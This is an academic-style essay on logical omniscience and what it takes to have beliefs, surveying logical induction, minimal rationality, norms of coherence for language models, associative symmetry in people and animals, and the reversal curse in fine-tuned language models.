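Garrabrant and colleagues require that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit the market by making potentially unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. An agent whose prices meet this requirement is called a logical inductor. They proved that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one, and showed that they have many desirable properties. For example, a logical inductor's prices converge, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability and give every provable sentence the price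 1.

The agent can also become confident of theorems before it proves them. If a fast program lists one theorem after another, the probability the agent assigns to the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proofs are far too long for it to have found by then. Reasoners do something similar when they become confident of a pattern before anybody has proved it.

All these guarantees are about the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if we change a logical inductor's prices in any way on finitely many days, it remains a logical inductor. An agent that believes the ten sentences and gives p5 a price of 0.01 for the first million days can therefore meet the requirement. Logical induction avoids the collapse argument because the agent never has to respect every obvious entailment on any particular day, but for the same reason the theory doesn't predict what the agent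 will miss today. The algorithm is also much too slow to run in practice.

### The cost of finding a premise

Duc noticed that his account depends on memory. To get from "A and (if A then B)" to "A and B", an agent has to use A twice, once for modus ponens and once to join it to B. If she forgets A after the first use, she can't finish. He therefore added an axiom that agents don't forget what they know while they are reasoning. The axiom can't cover everything an agent knows, because an agent who knows that she doesn't know B may stop knowing this once she works B out.

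*A Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Resource-Bounded Agents* (2019) describes agents that can learn, forget and apply inference rules. But a person who remembers modus ponens can still fail to recall the premise she needs.

Suppose the ten sentences are scattered among a million others in the agent's store. Getting from p1 to p4 still takes three steps by Bjerring and Skipper's count. But if the agent has to search the whole store for each conditional, it may need three million look-ups. If the store indexes conditionals by their "if" part, three look-ups are enough. That index doesn't help an agent that has p4 and wants to know which conditional leads to it, just as Elga and Rayo's phone book didn't help the hacker who had only a number. In Konolige's model the base is a set of sentences, which has no order or index, so the model represents all these agents the same way.

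One older approach allows for such differences. In models of algorithmic knowledge, which Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi introduced in 1994, an agent has an algorithm that answers "Yes", "No" or "?" when given a sentence. She knows the sentence if the answer is "Yes". The algorithm can search a store in any order and stop at any point, so it can represent our agent, with or without an index. But any algorithm is allowed, so the model makes no predictions until we know which one the agent uses. *The problem of logical omniscience* (Estrup, 2025) tracks how much computation an agent's inferences take as she carries out a task using a strategy she has chosen, which at least makes the strategy part of the description.

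Thomason thinks we need a theory of what people can readily infer from a given body of evidence. In his example, a hospital removes the names from its patients' records and releases the records, but someone may still identify a patient by combining them with information on the web. Each inference may be easy. The patient's privacy depends on how hard it is to find the right information and combine it, and counting deductive steps doesn't measure that.

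Reversals are a similar case. Getting from "Oslo is north of Rome" to "Rome is south of Oslo" takes only one step, so a limit on the number of steps can't explain why an agent that manages longer inferences misses this one. An agent that lacks the reversal rule, as in Konolige's model, should fail even when shown the first sentence, while an agent that has the rule but can't find the sentence in memory should succeed once shown it.

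## How many consequences must a system draw before it counts as having beliefs?

Resource-bounded logics assume an agent that already has beliefs and model which consequences it draws. They leave open whether an agent could miss so many consequences that it has no beliefs at all. Suppose someone says that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains, then carries on with her picnic below the dam, although she wants to live. Anyone can have one such lapse, but if her actions were always this disconnected from what she said, we would begin to doubt that she believed any of it.

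Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder 2026) quotes Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's summary of this view. Rational systems draw consequences, so on this view any system with beliefs must draw some of their consequences. How many it must draw depends on how rational it has to be.

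### A largely coherent pattern

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett set a high standard for having beliefs, at least in the passages that Cherniak (1981) quotes in *Minimal Rationality*. Davidson held that we can attribute beliefs to people only if we find "a large degree of rationality and consistency" in what they do, believe and want. One reason to think so is that a single action is evidence of a belief only in combination with other attitudes. Taking an umbrella suggests that a woman expects rain if she also thinks umbrellas keep rain off and would rather stay dry. If we could assume anything about her other attitudes, taking the umbrella would not be evidence of any particular belief.

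Davidson doubted that anything could clearly convince us that a man prefers a to b, b to c and c to a at the same time. Dennett wrote that our grounds for ascribing any beliefs to something weaken as we uncover apparent irrationality in it. He asked what could guide us in choosing a standard short of perfect rationality.

Cherniak thinks both of them slide from a large degree of rationality to perfect rationality. People sometimes have circular preferences, and often the best explanation of what they say and do is that their preferences are inconsistent. If a conclusion would take longer to derive than the universe will last, a person's failure to derive it is no evidence that she doesn't believe the premises.

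### Some of the useful inferences

Cherniak argues for a lower standard by ruling out two extremes. The first is the assent theory, on which a person believes exactly what she would affirm. This theory requires no inferences and allows any number of contradictions. It also can't be used to predict what she will do, apart from what she will affirm. At the other extreme, a believer does everything that would help to satisfy her desires if her beliefs were true, and so draws every consequence that would be useful to her. Nobody meets that standard. Many mathematicians have badly wanted to know whether Goldbach's conjecture follows from the axioms of number theory and couldn't work it out, but we still say they accept the axioms.

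Yet we often predict what people will do from their beliefs. In Cherniak's example, Sherlock Holmes wants to find a photograph that his opponent has hidden, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", then watches where she runs. The plan works because she draws a few obvious conclusions from her beliefs about smoke and fire. The assent theory gives Holmes no reason to expect this, and the ideal standard doesn't apply to her because she is sometimes careless, like everybody else. Cherniak concludes that we must be using a standard between these two, which he calls the minimal inference condition. Under this condition, a person with a given set of beliefs and desires would make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that appear useful from her point of view.

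An agent must also refrain from enough of the actions that make no sense given the beliefs and desires we attribute to her. Otherwise, a creature that behaved at random would qualify as having any set of beliefs we attributed to it, because given enough time it would do some of the right things.

No number of inferences is enough by itself. Someone who starts from p and derives "p and p", then "p and p and p", and so on, can make as many sound inferences as she has time for. Cherniak says that such a person can't have beliefs, because none of these inferences would help her do anything.

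Cherniak's condition is vague about which inferences a believer has to make, and he doesn't think a general answer exists. He replies to Dennett that the psychology of the particular subject guides which inferences to require. For people, this includes facts about memory and which inferences are easy. Suppose a man has in mind both that his landlord gets angry whenever he plays the trumpet and that he is playing it now. If he can't conclude that the landlord will be angry, something is badly wrong with him, but the same failure is ordinary if he has both beliefs and hasn't put them together yet. Cherniak therefore applies a stricter condition to the beliefs a person is considering at the moment than to the rest. He leaves open whether there is any inference, even modus ponens, that every believer must be able to make.

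For a language model, the closest parallel to this distinction is the one between information in the context and information in the weights. By analogy, a model that missed an easy consequence of two sentences in its prompt would do worse by Cherniak's standard than one that missed a consequence of two facts it had learned in training. But we can't borrow the human ranking of easy and hard inferences, because a model may find different things easy. This makes the standard hard to fail, since we could excuse any missed consequence by declaring the inference infeasible for that system. To avoid this, we need evidence of what is feasible for the system that is independent of the failures we want to excuse.

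Cherniak's condition avoids the collapse argument because it requires believers to draw only some of the obvious consequences of their beliefs. If they had to draw every obvious consequence, the argument would make them logically omniscient. *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* makes the same point about perfectly rational people. Declan Smithies accepts that rationality requires logical omniscience, and argues that our ordinary judgments about who is rational support this. He could be right without contradicting Cherniak, who asks what it takes to have beliefs, however imperfect.

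### Silence and denial

Cherniak has a separate condition for consistency, under which a believer would eliminate some, but not necessarily all, of the inconsistencies that arose among her beliefs. Closure and consistency are easy to confuse, because a person who denies a consequence of her beliefs violates both. If p entails q and an agent believes p, she could have any of four attitudes to q.

| What else the agent believes | Closure, as far as q is concerned | Consistency |
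|---|---|---|
| q | satisfied | satisfied |
| neither q nor not-q | violated | satisfied |
| not-q | violated | violated |
| both q and not-q | satisfied | violated |

Someone who believes that Oslo is north of Rome and has no view on whether Rome is south of Oslo has a gap in her beliefs, but everything she believes could be true. If she believes that Rome is *not* south of Oslo, at least one of her beliefs is false. The second failure is more serious and is also stronger evidence that she does not believe Oslo is north of Rome, because the two beliefs would lead her to plan a trip between the cities in conflicting ways.

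Consistency and closure under entailment are separate demands only for agents that can have no opinion on some questions. Suppose that for every q, an agent believes either q or not-q. If it believes p but doesn't believe some consequence q, then it believes not-q, and p and not-q can't both be true. Such an agent can be consistent only if its beliefs are closed under entailment. So if a language model answers every yes-or-no question, and we take each answer to express a belief, the model has to be logically omniscient to avoid contradicting itself.

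Maintaining consistency also takes some inference, since a contradiction may show up only after several steps. Even after finding one, an agent may have no good way to repair it. Harman (1984) argues in *Logic and Reasoning* that a person who discovers an inconsistency but lacks the time or ability to find the best response should sometimes live with it and try to isolate it. He thinks most ordinary people should take this attitude to many paradoxes.

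### Consequences that aren't worth storing

Harman's objection that people have no reason to spend effort on pointless consequences comes from a principle he calls clutter avoidance. He describes reasoning as a procedure for changing one's beliefs, whereas principles of logic such as modus ponens concern only what implies what. A mind is finite, and filling it with as many consequences as possible would waste time and leave no room for anything else. So it can be unreasonable to add a consequence even when one sees that it follows.

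The principle applies only to explicit beliefs. Harman says that people also believe that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, that 10,002 + 1 = 10,003, and so on without end, because these obviously follow from what they believe explicitly. He calls these beliefs, which don't take up room, implicit. His sense of the word is narrower than Levesque's, which also covers remote consequences. If we also count obvious consequences of *implicit* beliefs, the collapse argument applies and the narrow sense becomes the broad one.

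Stalnaker, who had argued against treating beliefs as stored sentences, made a similar point in his 1991 paper. Minimal rationality may well require a person to believe the obvious consequences of her beliefs, but it is implausible that it requires her to store each one. A person who stores only the sentence "Oslo is north of Rome" therefore meets the requirement, provided she can say that Rome is south of Oslo when it matters.

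The wish to avoid clutter doesn't excuse failing to draw a consequence once somebody has asked about it, though. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) discusses Jane Friedman's version of Harman's principle, which forbids believing anything in which one has no interest. Suppose you believe that it will rain and that, if it does, your neighbour will take an umbrella. You don't care what she takes, but the question crosses your mind while you are walking the dog. Surely you may conclude that she will take an umbrella. Friedman could reply that merely considering the question gives you an interest in it, but then her principle would no longer be about practical interests. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues suggest that if there is a norm against clutter, it governs which questions to take up, not which answers to believe.

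This seems right, and it limits what avoiding clutter can excuse in a language model. It might justify storing each fact in one direction only during training, because also storing every converse would take up room. But when a user asks for the converse, the question has come up, and the model needs some way to get from the stored fact to the answer.

### Do norms of coherence apply to language models?

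A system that misses consequences might be breaking a norm of rationality, or such norms might not apply to it. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, call the first kind of system irrational and the second arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster's failure to draw conclusions is not a fault, because a toaster is arational.

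Hofweber and colleagues argue that a merely pre-trained language model generally has no beliefs, even if its internal states represent things. On their account, a false belief is defective just because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining that one is head chef at a French restaurant when one isn't. A merely pre-trained model has only learned to predict how texts continue, so its internal states work as they should if they help with that prediction. Even if the model contains a representation of the world, a false but simpler one might help more.

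Further training can change this. If human raters reward a model for true answers, its internal states acquire the additional function of being true, and can become beliefs. Inconsistent beliefs can't all be true, so a norm of consistency now applies. Consistency would hinder a model that has only been pre-trained, because the text it has to predict is full of contradictions. Hofweber and colleagues think that connecting a model to a camera, or training it on texts selected for their truth, could have the same effect as rewarding true answers.

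They acknowledge that raters can reward only what the raters believe is true. Their account also makes belief depend on a model's history. Two models with identical weights could differ in whether they have beliefs, if only one got those weights from training for truth. An interpretationist would have to treat the two alike, because they behave the same way.

For Hofweber and colleagues, having beliefs doesn't require drawing any particular number of consequences. Consequences matter only for whether a model that has beliefs is rational. The norm of consistency forbids the model to deny anything that follows from its beliefs, but permits it to have no opinion about it. Their norms for degrees of belief are much stricter.

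### Belief as a ratio of yes to no

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text, so we need some way to get from these to its confidence in a claim. Hofweber and colleagues ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and look at the probabilities it gives to the possible replies. Let as(p) be the total probability of replies that assent, such as "yes", "sure" and "indeed", and let ds(p) be the total probability of replies that dissent. The model's credence in p, meaning its degree of belief, is

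cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If the model gives assent a probability of 0.12, dissent 0.48 and everything else 0.40, its credence is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.48) = 0.2. One can approximate this by counting only "yes" and "no".

The definition doesn't link one claim to another. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 that Oslo is north of Rome and of 0.1 that Rome is south of Oslo. On this definition it firmly believes the first and disbelieves the second, so the definition doesn't even require closure under equivalence. We can say that the model denies a consequence of a claim and still say that it believes the claim.

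The norm enters through an argument about accuracy that Hofweber and colleagues take from James Joyce. We measure a set of credences by how far each is from 1 if the claim is true, or from 0 if it is false, and add up the squares of these distances. A lower total is better. In the example, the two claims are either both true or both false:

| Credences | Total if both are true | Total if both are false |
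|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 0.525 and 0.525 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The second pair is more accurate whatever the geography of Europe turns out to be. Joyce proved that any credences that break the laws of probability have a coherent rival like this. A model that aims at truth therefore ought to have coherent credences, and so ought to be logically omniscient. (The argument doesn't tell the model which credence to change. It would do better still to raise the second to 0.95, if Oslo is in fact north of Rome.)

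The formula can return what looks like a mild belief for a model that almost always replies that it doesn't know. If the probability of assent is 0.02 and the probability of dissent is 0.01, the formula ignores the other 0.97 and gives a credence of 0.67. Hofweber and colleagues leave out other replies deliberately, because a model may avoid a question for reasons unrelated to what it believes. But "I don't know" is often the answer one would expect from a system that has missed a consequence, and the formula can give that system the same credence as one that holds an opinion.

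The definition also allows a model to say "no" to p without saying "yes" to not-p, or the reverse. A model with a strong tendency to agree might have a credence of 0.9 in both p and not-p. Hofweber and colleagues accept this result because they regard the match between the two answers as a norm for rational believers. Anyone who tests whether a model denies a consequence should therefore ask about both the consequence and its negation. The definition covers only belief as revealed in answers, and Hofweber and colleagues say that it won't work for models that can lie.

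### Incoherence from consistent texts

Hofweber and colleagues blame incoherent training text for much of the incoherence in pre-trained models, but a model can also become incoherent by learning from texts that are individually consistent. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson trained small language models from scratch on an artificial language in which each sentence puts two of 200 names in order. The language's rules include transitivity and a simple kind of reversal they call duality, which makes "a comes before b" equivalent to "b comes after a".

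Betz and Richardson elicited inconsistent degrees of belief from the models, even though the training texts were consistent. These degrees of belief gradually became more coherent as the models trained further on texts they had generated.

Betz and Richardson mention voting paradoxes as a possible reason for such inconsistency. Suppose one writer ranks three things a, b, c, another ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three writers put a before b, two put b before c, and two put c before a. A system that went along with the majority on each question would end up with a circular ranking. Two-thirds confidence in each of these claims is coherent, since it results from giving each writer's ranking a probability of one third. The contradiction appears only if we treat the more likely answer to each question as an outright belief.

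Betz and Richardson concluded that the pre-trained models then available had no beliefs, because earlier evidence showed that such models gave inconsistent answers and mishandled negation. Their standard is close to Davidson's high one, and Cherniak's objection applies to it, since people also contradict themselves. The evidence could support their conclusion only if the inconsistency was so widespread that attributing beliefs to the models didn't help predict anything.

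### Do a model's answers predict its decisions?

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed conditions for attributing beliefs to language models. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026), the conditions include accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and Herrmann and Levinstein oppose relying on a single verbal report. If these words have their ordinary senses, only coherence directly concerns consequences. A model that denied the converse of something it believed would be less coherent, but it could still be accurate about most things, treat different subjects alike and use its information in deciding what to do. We can't tell from the names of the conditions how much coherence a system can lose and still count as having beliefs.

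The condition of use addresses Cherniak's complaint about the assent theory. The ratio of yes to no is a graded version of that theory, and by itself it gives no reason to expect a model to act on its answers. Smolin and Wilder tested whether models act on their answers. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average outcome. For each case, they asked for three probability judgments and thirteen decisions, such as whether to screen the patient.

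Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. In one prompt, the model was supposed to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least a third. In another, it could take a bet that gained two points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise. In the third, missing a case counted as twice as bad as screening a healthy patient. Somebody who only wants the best average result should decide the same way in all three, so any differences would be framing effects.

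Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all sixteen outputs with a single hidden number between 0 and 1 for each case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief. They required the probability of each positive decision to rise with that number. They estimated the number from a model's probability judgments and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by how often the outputs were ranked in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. For highly capable models, the scores were between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the outputs. Weaker models did much worse, and many of them needed more confidence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

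For the best models, the answer to a single request for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other outputs combined. This supports using a model's answers as a measure of its beliefs, as Hofweber and colleagues propose. However, each prompt included an instruction to write out the reasoning first, so a model could have worked out a probability afresh each time and then applied the rule in the prompt. That would still be acting on an estimate, but we would learn little from it about latent inference.

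In a further test with two of the models, Smolin and Wilder sampled several passages of written reasoning about the same case and asked for a probability several times after each. About half the variation in the answers depended on which passage preceded them. So it may be wrong to ask how many consequences "the model" draws, because one run can reach a conclusion that another run with the same weights doesn't.

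All sixteen outputs in a case concern the same claim, for instance that this patient has kidney disease, so a model could do perfectly on the test and still miss everything that claim implies about anything else. The matched decisions test something like closure under equivalence, but only for different ways of posing one decision. One could extend the method to reversals by asking some questions that start from A and others that start from B, then checking whether the same hidden number predicts both sets of answers. Smolin and Wilder found that allowing a second hidden number made almost no difference to their predictions, but it should make a large difference in the reversal test if the model can't reverse what it has learned.

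Freedman and Toni studied whether models can also say what their decisions depend on. The models chose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, such as efficacy and safety. Neither option was better on all four. Freedman and Toni used four families of models in two settings each, and collected 4,800 responses to 400 problems for each setting and theme. They then fitted a formula that multiplies the difference between the options on each attribute by a weight and adds up the results. On new problems, the formula matched the models' choices 80.4 per cent of the time.

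The models also named one attribute as the most important, and it was the one that contributed most according to the formula in only 61 per cent of cases. This figure is low partly because the formula sometimes predicts the wrong option. Its most important attribute then favours that option, so a model that names an attribute in favour of its actual choice can't agree. Without those cases, agreement rises to about 76 per cent. But some agreement is easy to get by luck, because an option is often better on only one or two attributes. When Freedman and Toni replaced one of the four drug attributes with something irrelevant, such as the thickness of the label's border, the models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3 per cent of cases.

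Freedman and Toni describe the models as having "superficial belief", because their choices follow stable priorities that they can only partly report. Elga and Rayo could represent this with separate rows for choosing and for explaining the choice. A model can have stable priorities without its beliefs being closed under entailment. For example, it could weigh safety the same way in every problem and never notice that, if the first drug is safer than the second, the second is less safe than the first.

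## Do people and animals infer the reverse of what they have learned?

People who have learned to go from A to B can usually also go from B to A, although they find it much harder to go backwards through a long sequence. Most animals trained to choose B when shown A do little better than chance when shown B and required to choose A. We readily say that people have beliefs, and many of us say the same of monkeys, so these results are a fair baseline for judging a language model that fails to infer the reverse of what it has learned.

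### Recalling the first word from the second

In a paired-associate experiment, people study pairs of unrelated items, such as "lamp–river", then see one item and try to recall the other. They see the first item in forward recall and the second in backward recall.

Hermann Ebbinghaus tested only himself, and used lists instead of pairs. In 1885 he reported that relearning a list of nonsense syllables a day later took him about a third less time than first learning it. When he learned the same list in reverse order, he saved about 12 per cent of the time, so learning it forwards had also helped him learn it backwards, though much less.

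Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz proposed in 1962 that anyone who forms an association from A to B also forms an equally strong one from B to A. Other experimenters had sometimes found that backward recall, producing A when shown B, was worse. Asch and Ebenholtz thought this was because some items are easier to produce than others, whatever the cue. With the pair "gex–river", for example, backward recall requires producing a nonsense syllable, which is harder than producing an ordinary word. It is harder still for someone who has practised saying only the second item of each pair. When both items were equally easy to produce, Asch and Ebenholtz found the associations equally strong in both directions.

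However, equal averages don't show that people use the same memory in both directions. In a 2002 review of associative symmetry, Michael Kahana therefore examined whether people recall the same pairs forwards and backwards. Suppose someone studies 100 pairs and recalls 60 in each direction. If each pair has two independent links, one for each direction, we should expect her to recall 36 pairs both ways, which is 60 per cent of 60. If each pair has a single link that works in both directions, she should recall the same 60 pairs both times.

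| Pairs recalled | Two independent links | One link for both directions |
|---|---|---|
| in both directions | 36 | 60 |
| forwards only | 24 | 0 |
| backwards only | 24 | 0 |
| in neither direction | 16 | 40 |

Real data are noisier than this, but Kahana found that they look much more like the last column. Success in one direction predicts success in the other almost as well as it predicts success on a second test in the same direction. (This doesn't prove that there is only one link, because paying attention to a pair could strengthen two separate links together.)

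### Sequences that run one way

The symmetry is much weaker when people learn things in a fixed order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) point out that people recite the alphabet and poems more slowly backwards than forwards. They also cite experiments in which people recalled lists less well backwards. In one, by Shu-Chen Li and Stephan Lewandowsky, changing the visual and spatial layout of the study material affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests that people use different methods for the two tasks.

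Even a sequence of three words can be easier to recall forwards than backwards. In an experiment from *Sleep Enforces the Temporal Order in Memory*, people learned 32 triplets of unrelated words, shown one word at a time. Two days later, the experimenters tested half of each person's remaining triplets forwards, giving the first word and asking for the second, then giving the second and asking for the third. They tested the other half backwards, starting from the third word. People did better forwards. Those who slept on the night after learning did better than those who stayed awake, but only when tested forwards.

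These are differences of degree, and people still recalled some of the words in the reverse direction. Berglund and colleagues say they know of no ordering effect in people as stark as the one they found in language models.

### Monkeys, baboons and children

Animals can't say what goes with what, so experimenters test them with choices. Sidman, Rauzin and colleagues (1982), in *A Search for Symmetry in the Conditional Discriminations of Rhesus Monkeys, Baboons, and Children*, trained monkeys to match lines with colours. When a monkey pressed a centre key showing a vertical or horizontal line, a green key and a red key lit up further out. The monkey earned a banana pellet for pressing green after a vertical line or red after a horizontal one.

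Once a monkey was choosing correctly on at least 90 per cent of trials, Sidman and colleagues mixed in trials with the roles swapped, in which a colour appeared in the centre and the monkey had to choose between the two lines. If it had learned that vertical goes with green, it should choose the vertical line after green. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The three monkeys scored between 49 and 56 per cent, and two baboons scored between 44 and 49. One baboon then had 20 more sessions in which it earned pellets for correct choices on the swapped trials, and its scores were still fluctuating after ten.

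Six children aged four and five did much the same task, with pennies as rewards. Four of them made almost no errors on the swapped trials. The fifth scored 56 per cent, and the sixth scored 17 per cent, partly because she pressed both keys at once on a third of the swapped trials. Both passed after Sidman and colleagues changed the training, but by then they had also taken the test more than once, so the new training may not be why they passed.

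Before the swapped trials, the animals had also practised matching lines to lines and colours to colours. They had already seen lines as choices and colours in the centre, so unfamiliarity with those roles can't easily explain their failure. Sidman and colleagues suspected that a monkey may learn "vertical in the centre, green at the side" instead of "vertical, green". Later experiments supported this. Iver Iversen and colleagues tested monkeys that could match a line to the same line, and found that their accuracy fell to chance when the first line was merely moved from the centre key to a side key.

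### Getting pigeons to reverse

In *A successful search for symmetry* (2015), Peter Urcuioli builds on this idea to explain when pigeons do reverse what they have learned. He used a procedure that shows all the stimuli one after another in the same place, so their order can matter but their position can't. A pigeon that earns food when red comes before a vertical line learns about red-first and vertical-second. A reversed trial contains vertical-first and red-second, which the pigeon may treat as two new stimuli.

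Suppose the pigeon also learns that red followed by red earns food, and that vertical followed by vertical does too. This training links red-first with red-second, and vertical-first with vertical-second. Together with the original pair, these links put all four in one group, so the pigeon should respond when vertical comes first and red second. Pigeons trained this way have shown symmetry. They seem to need extra experience to treat red as the same thing in both positions, but the children apparently didn't.

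Successes like this are uncommon. Of 24 studies of animals published by 2007, 11 found no symmetry, 10 had mixed or ambiguous results and three found it clearly, two of them in sea lions. Two chimpanzees had practised matching symbols to objects and objects to symbols for years, but they still performed at chance when experimenters tested them on new pairs of colours and shapes. In *An update on the search for symmetry in nonhumans*, Lionello-DeNolf (2021) reviewed 16 further studies and concluded that it is still hard to design training that promotes symmetry. She also warned that researchers need to check what is controlling an animal's choices when it passes.

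A learner can also score near chance on reversed pairs and still have a weak reverse association. In *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)*, baboons learned pairs in one direction and then had to learn reversed pairs, some consistent with the original ones and some inconsistent. If the baboons had fully reversed what they knew, they would have started at 100 per cent on the consistent pairs and 0 per cent on the inconsistent ones. They started at 54.1 and 45.6 per cent. But consistency shortened the learning by about a third, while inconsistency lengthened it by about three-quarters. Like Ebbinghaus, the baboons had stored something that made the reverse easier to learn, even though it hardly helped them answer at first.

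Sorting stimuli into categories has not helped baboons infer the reverse of what they have learned, as the title of *Categorization does not promote symmetry in Guinea baboons (Papio papio)* (2016) indicates.

### Brain responses to a reversed pair

Monkeys may know more than their key presses show. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2023), in *Brain mechanisms of reversible symbolic reference*, avoided this problem by measuring brain activity, which doesn't require subjects to make a choice. People and macaques became familiar with pairs of stimuli that always appeared in the same order. The experimenters then scanned them while presenting pairs that did and didn't fit what they had learned, in both the original and reverse order.

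A brain that has learned a pair should respond differently when the wrong item follows. The human brains did so for both orders of the pair, across a wide network that included language areas. In the macaques, van Kerkoerle and colleagues found this response only for the order they had learned, and mostly in sensory areas. They suggest that a network specific to humans may make associations reversible.

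One reviewer for the journal *eLife* pointed out that the effect was far more pronounced in the humans than in the monkeys, and that the monkeys might have been less attentive or learned the pairs less well. If their forward association was weak, any reverse association could be even weaker, and too small to detect. The baboons' faster relearning is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

The human evidence also had a flaw. Navarro and Wasserman (2025) noted in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training* that nearly all earlier demonstrations had accidentally trained the reverse direction, shown both items at once, or done both. A person who sees both items together can look from B to A as easily as from A to B, and so learn the reverse directly.

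Navarro and Wasserman trained people on sets of pairs where reversing would lead to errors. For example, if A goes to B and B goes to C, a person who has formed a link from B back to A may be drawn to A when the right answer is C. In their second experiment, they also left a one-second gap between the two items. People showed clear symmetry in both experiments, even though the training gave them no reason to reverse the pairs.

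### Does the reverse follow from what the animal learned?

A monkey may fail Sidman's test without missing a consequence of anything it believes. Suppose it has learned "if the line is vertical, press green". That rule doesn't entail "if the colour is green, press vertical". Similarly, someone who knows to go to the car park if the fire alarm rings doesn't conclude that she should ring the alarm if she is in the car park.

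The reverse does follow if the monkey has learned that vertical and green go together, because that relation is symmetric. Sidman and colleagues similarly argued that an animal is truly matching one stimulus to another only if it treats them as equivalent, which requires symmetry, and that otherwise it has learned only an "if … then" rule. On this view, the failures are evidence about *what* the animals learned.

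This makes the animal tests an imperfect baseline for sentences like "Oslo is north of Rome". Someone who believes that sentence but not "Rome is south of Oslo" violates closure under equivalence, whereas a monkey that has only an "if … then" rule violates no closure principle by guessing when it is tested on the reverse.

People often reverse conditionals when they shouldn't. Suppose we tell them that if Maria took the train, she is in Lyon, and then that she is in Lyon. It doesn't follow that she took the train, since she could have driven. But in Walter Schroyens and Walter Schaeken's 2003 meta-analysis of such experiments, more than half of the responses accepted this kind of inference. So a readiness to reverse things would help in Sidman's test, but it isn't always a sign of good logic.

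In the same meta-analysis, people sometimes missed valid one-step deductions. They accepted modus ponens about 97 per cent of the time, but modus tollens (the step from "not q" to "not p") only about three-quarters of the time. Both premises were in front of them, so memory can't explain the difference.

### Recalling the reverse and accepting it

Many people who are asked which letter comes before Q have to start a few letters earlier and recite up to Q. Hardly anyone who knows the alphabet would hesitate if asked whether P comes before Q. Both answers rest on the same belief, but only the first question requires people to recall P. Experiments on backward recall use the first kind of question, so poor backward recall is weak evidence that someone would reject the reverse when shown both items.

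Sidman's test is more like the question about P and Q. The green key and the vertical line are both lit when the monkey chooses, so it doesn't have to produce the answer from memory. It does have to remember that the two go together, because nothing on the keys shows this. If the monkey performs at chance, that is stronger evidence of a missing association than poor backward recall would be, provided the change of position or order hasn't confused it. When people reject modus tollens, they don't have to remember the connection, because the conditional states it.

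These differences also matter when we test a language model. Asking it to name A when the prompt contains only B is like testing backward recall. Asking it to pick A from a list is closer to Sidman's test, and putting "A is B" in the prompt tests whether it can infer the reverse at all.

Psychologists don't usually take poor backward recall to show that a person lacks a belief. Asch and Ebenholtz attributed it to difficulty producing certain items, which assumes that the association exists. Similarly, people who reject modus tollens can still believe the conditional while missing one of its consequences, which Cherniak's minimal standard for having beliefs allows.

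Sidman and colleagues declined to describe what their monkeys and baboons did as "matching to sample", but they didn't discuss belief. They also left open whether the animals' experience or their species explained the result. A monkey that reliably presses green after a vertical line has learned something about what earns a pellet, and its performance on the swapped trials gives us no reason to deny that.

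## What happens when a language model learns a relation in one direction?

A language model trained on "A is B" usually learns to produce B when its prompt contains A. Unless it is also trained to predict A from B, a prompt containing B makes it no more likely to produce A than a random name. But the same model can easily reverse the relation when "A is B" is in its prompt.

### Invented people, described in one order

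Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse in 2023. They used GPT-4 to make up names and descriptions for fictional people, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", so that they could control what a model had read about each one. They then fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-3, training the existing models further on sentences about these people.

The sentences came in three sets of 30 facts. In the first set, the name always preceded the description, and in the second, the description always preceded the name. The third set gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models could learn that such facts can be turned round. Every fact in the first two sets had 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. The test questions used new wordings. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights), gave these results:

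| Order in training | Correct, same order | Correct, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

An answer had to match exactly, which is harder with a long description than with a name, and this partly explains the 50 per cent.

A model that gives the wrong name might still assign the correct one a slightly higher probability than other names, so Berglund and colleagues also tested for this. They gave the models descriptions from the first set and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training sentences. They found no statistically significant difference in twelve runs, three for each of four model sizes. In one run with the largest model, the correct name had a typical probability of about 1 in 35,000, and the random name about 1 in 29,000.

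In eleven of the twelve runs, the correct name was actually a little less likely than the random one. This may be because some of the random names came from the second set, where the model had practised producing names after descriptions. (The test also wouldn't detect a memory that only makes the reverse easier to learn later, like the one in the baboons.)

Changing the training settings didn't help, and neither did switching to Llama, a different family of models. Berglund and colleagues also enlarged the training set to 40,000 documents for the smallest GPT-3, which has 350 million parameters, and its accuracy on reversed questions stayed at zero. But when they put the original sentence in the prompt, together with three worked examples of reversal, every size of GPT-3, including this one, reversed it more than 96 per cent of the time.

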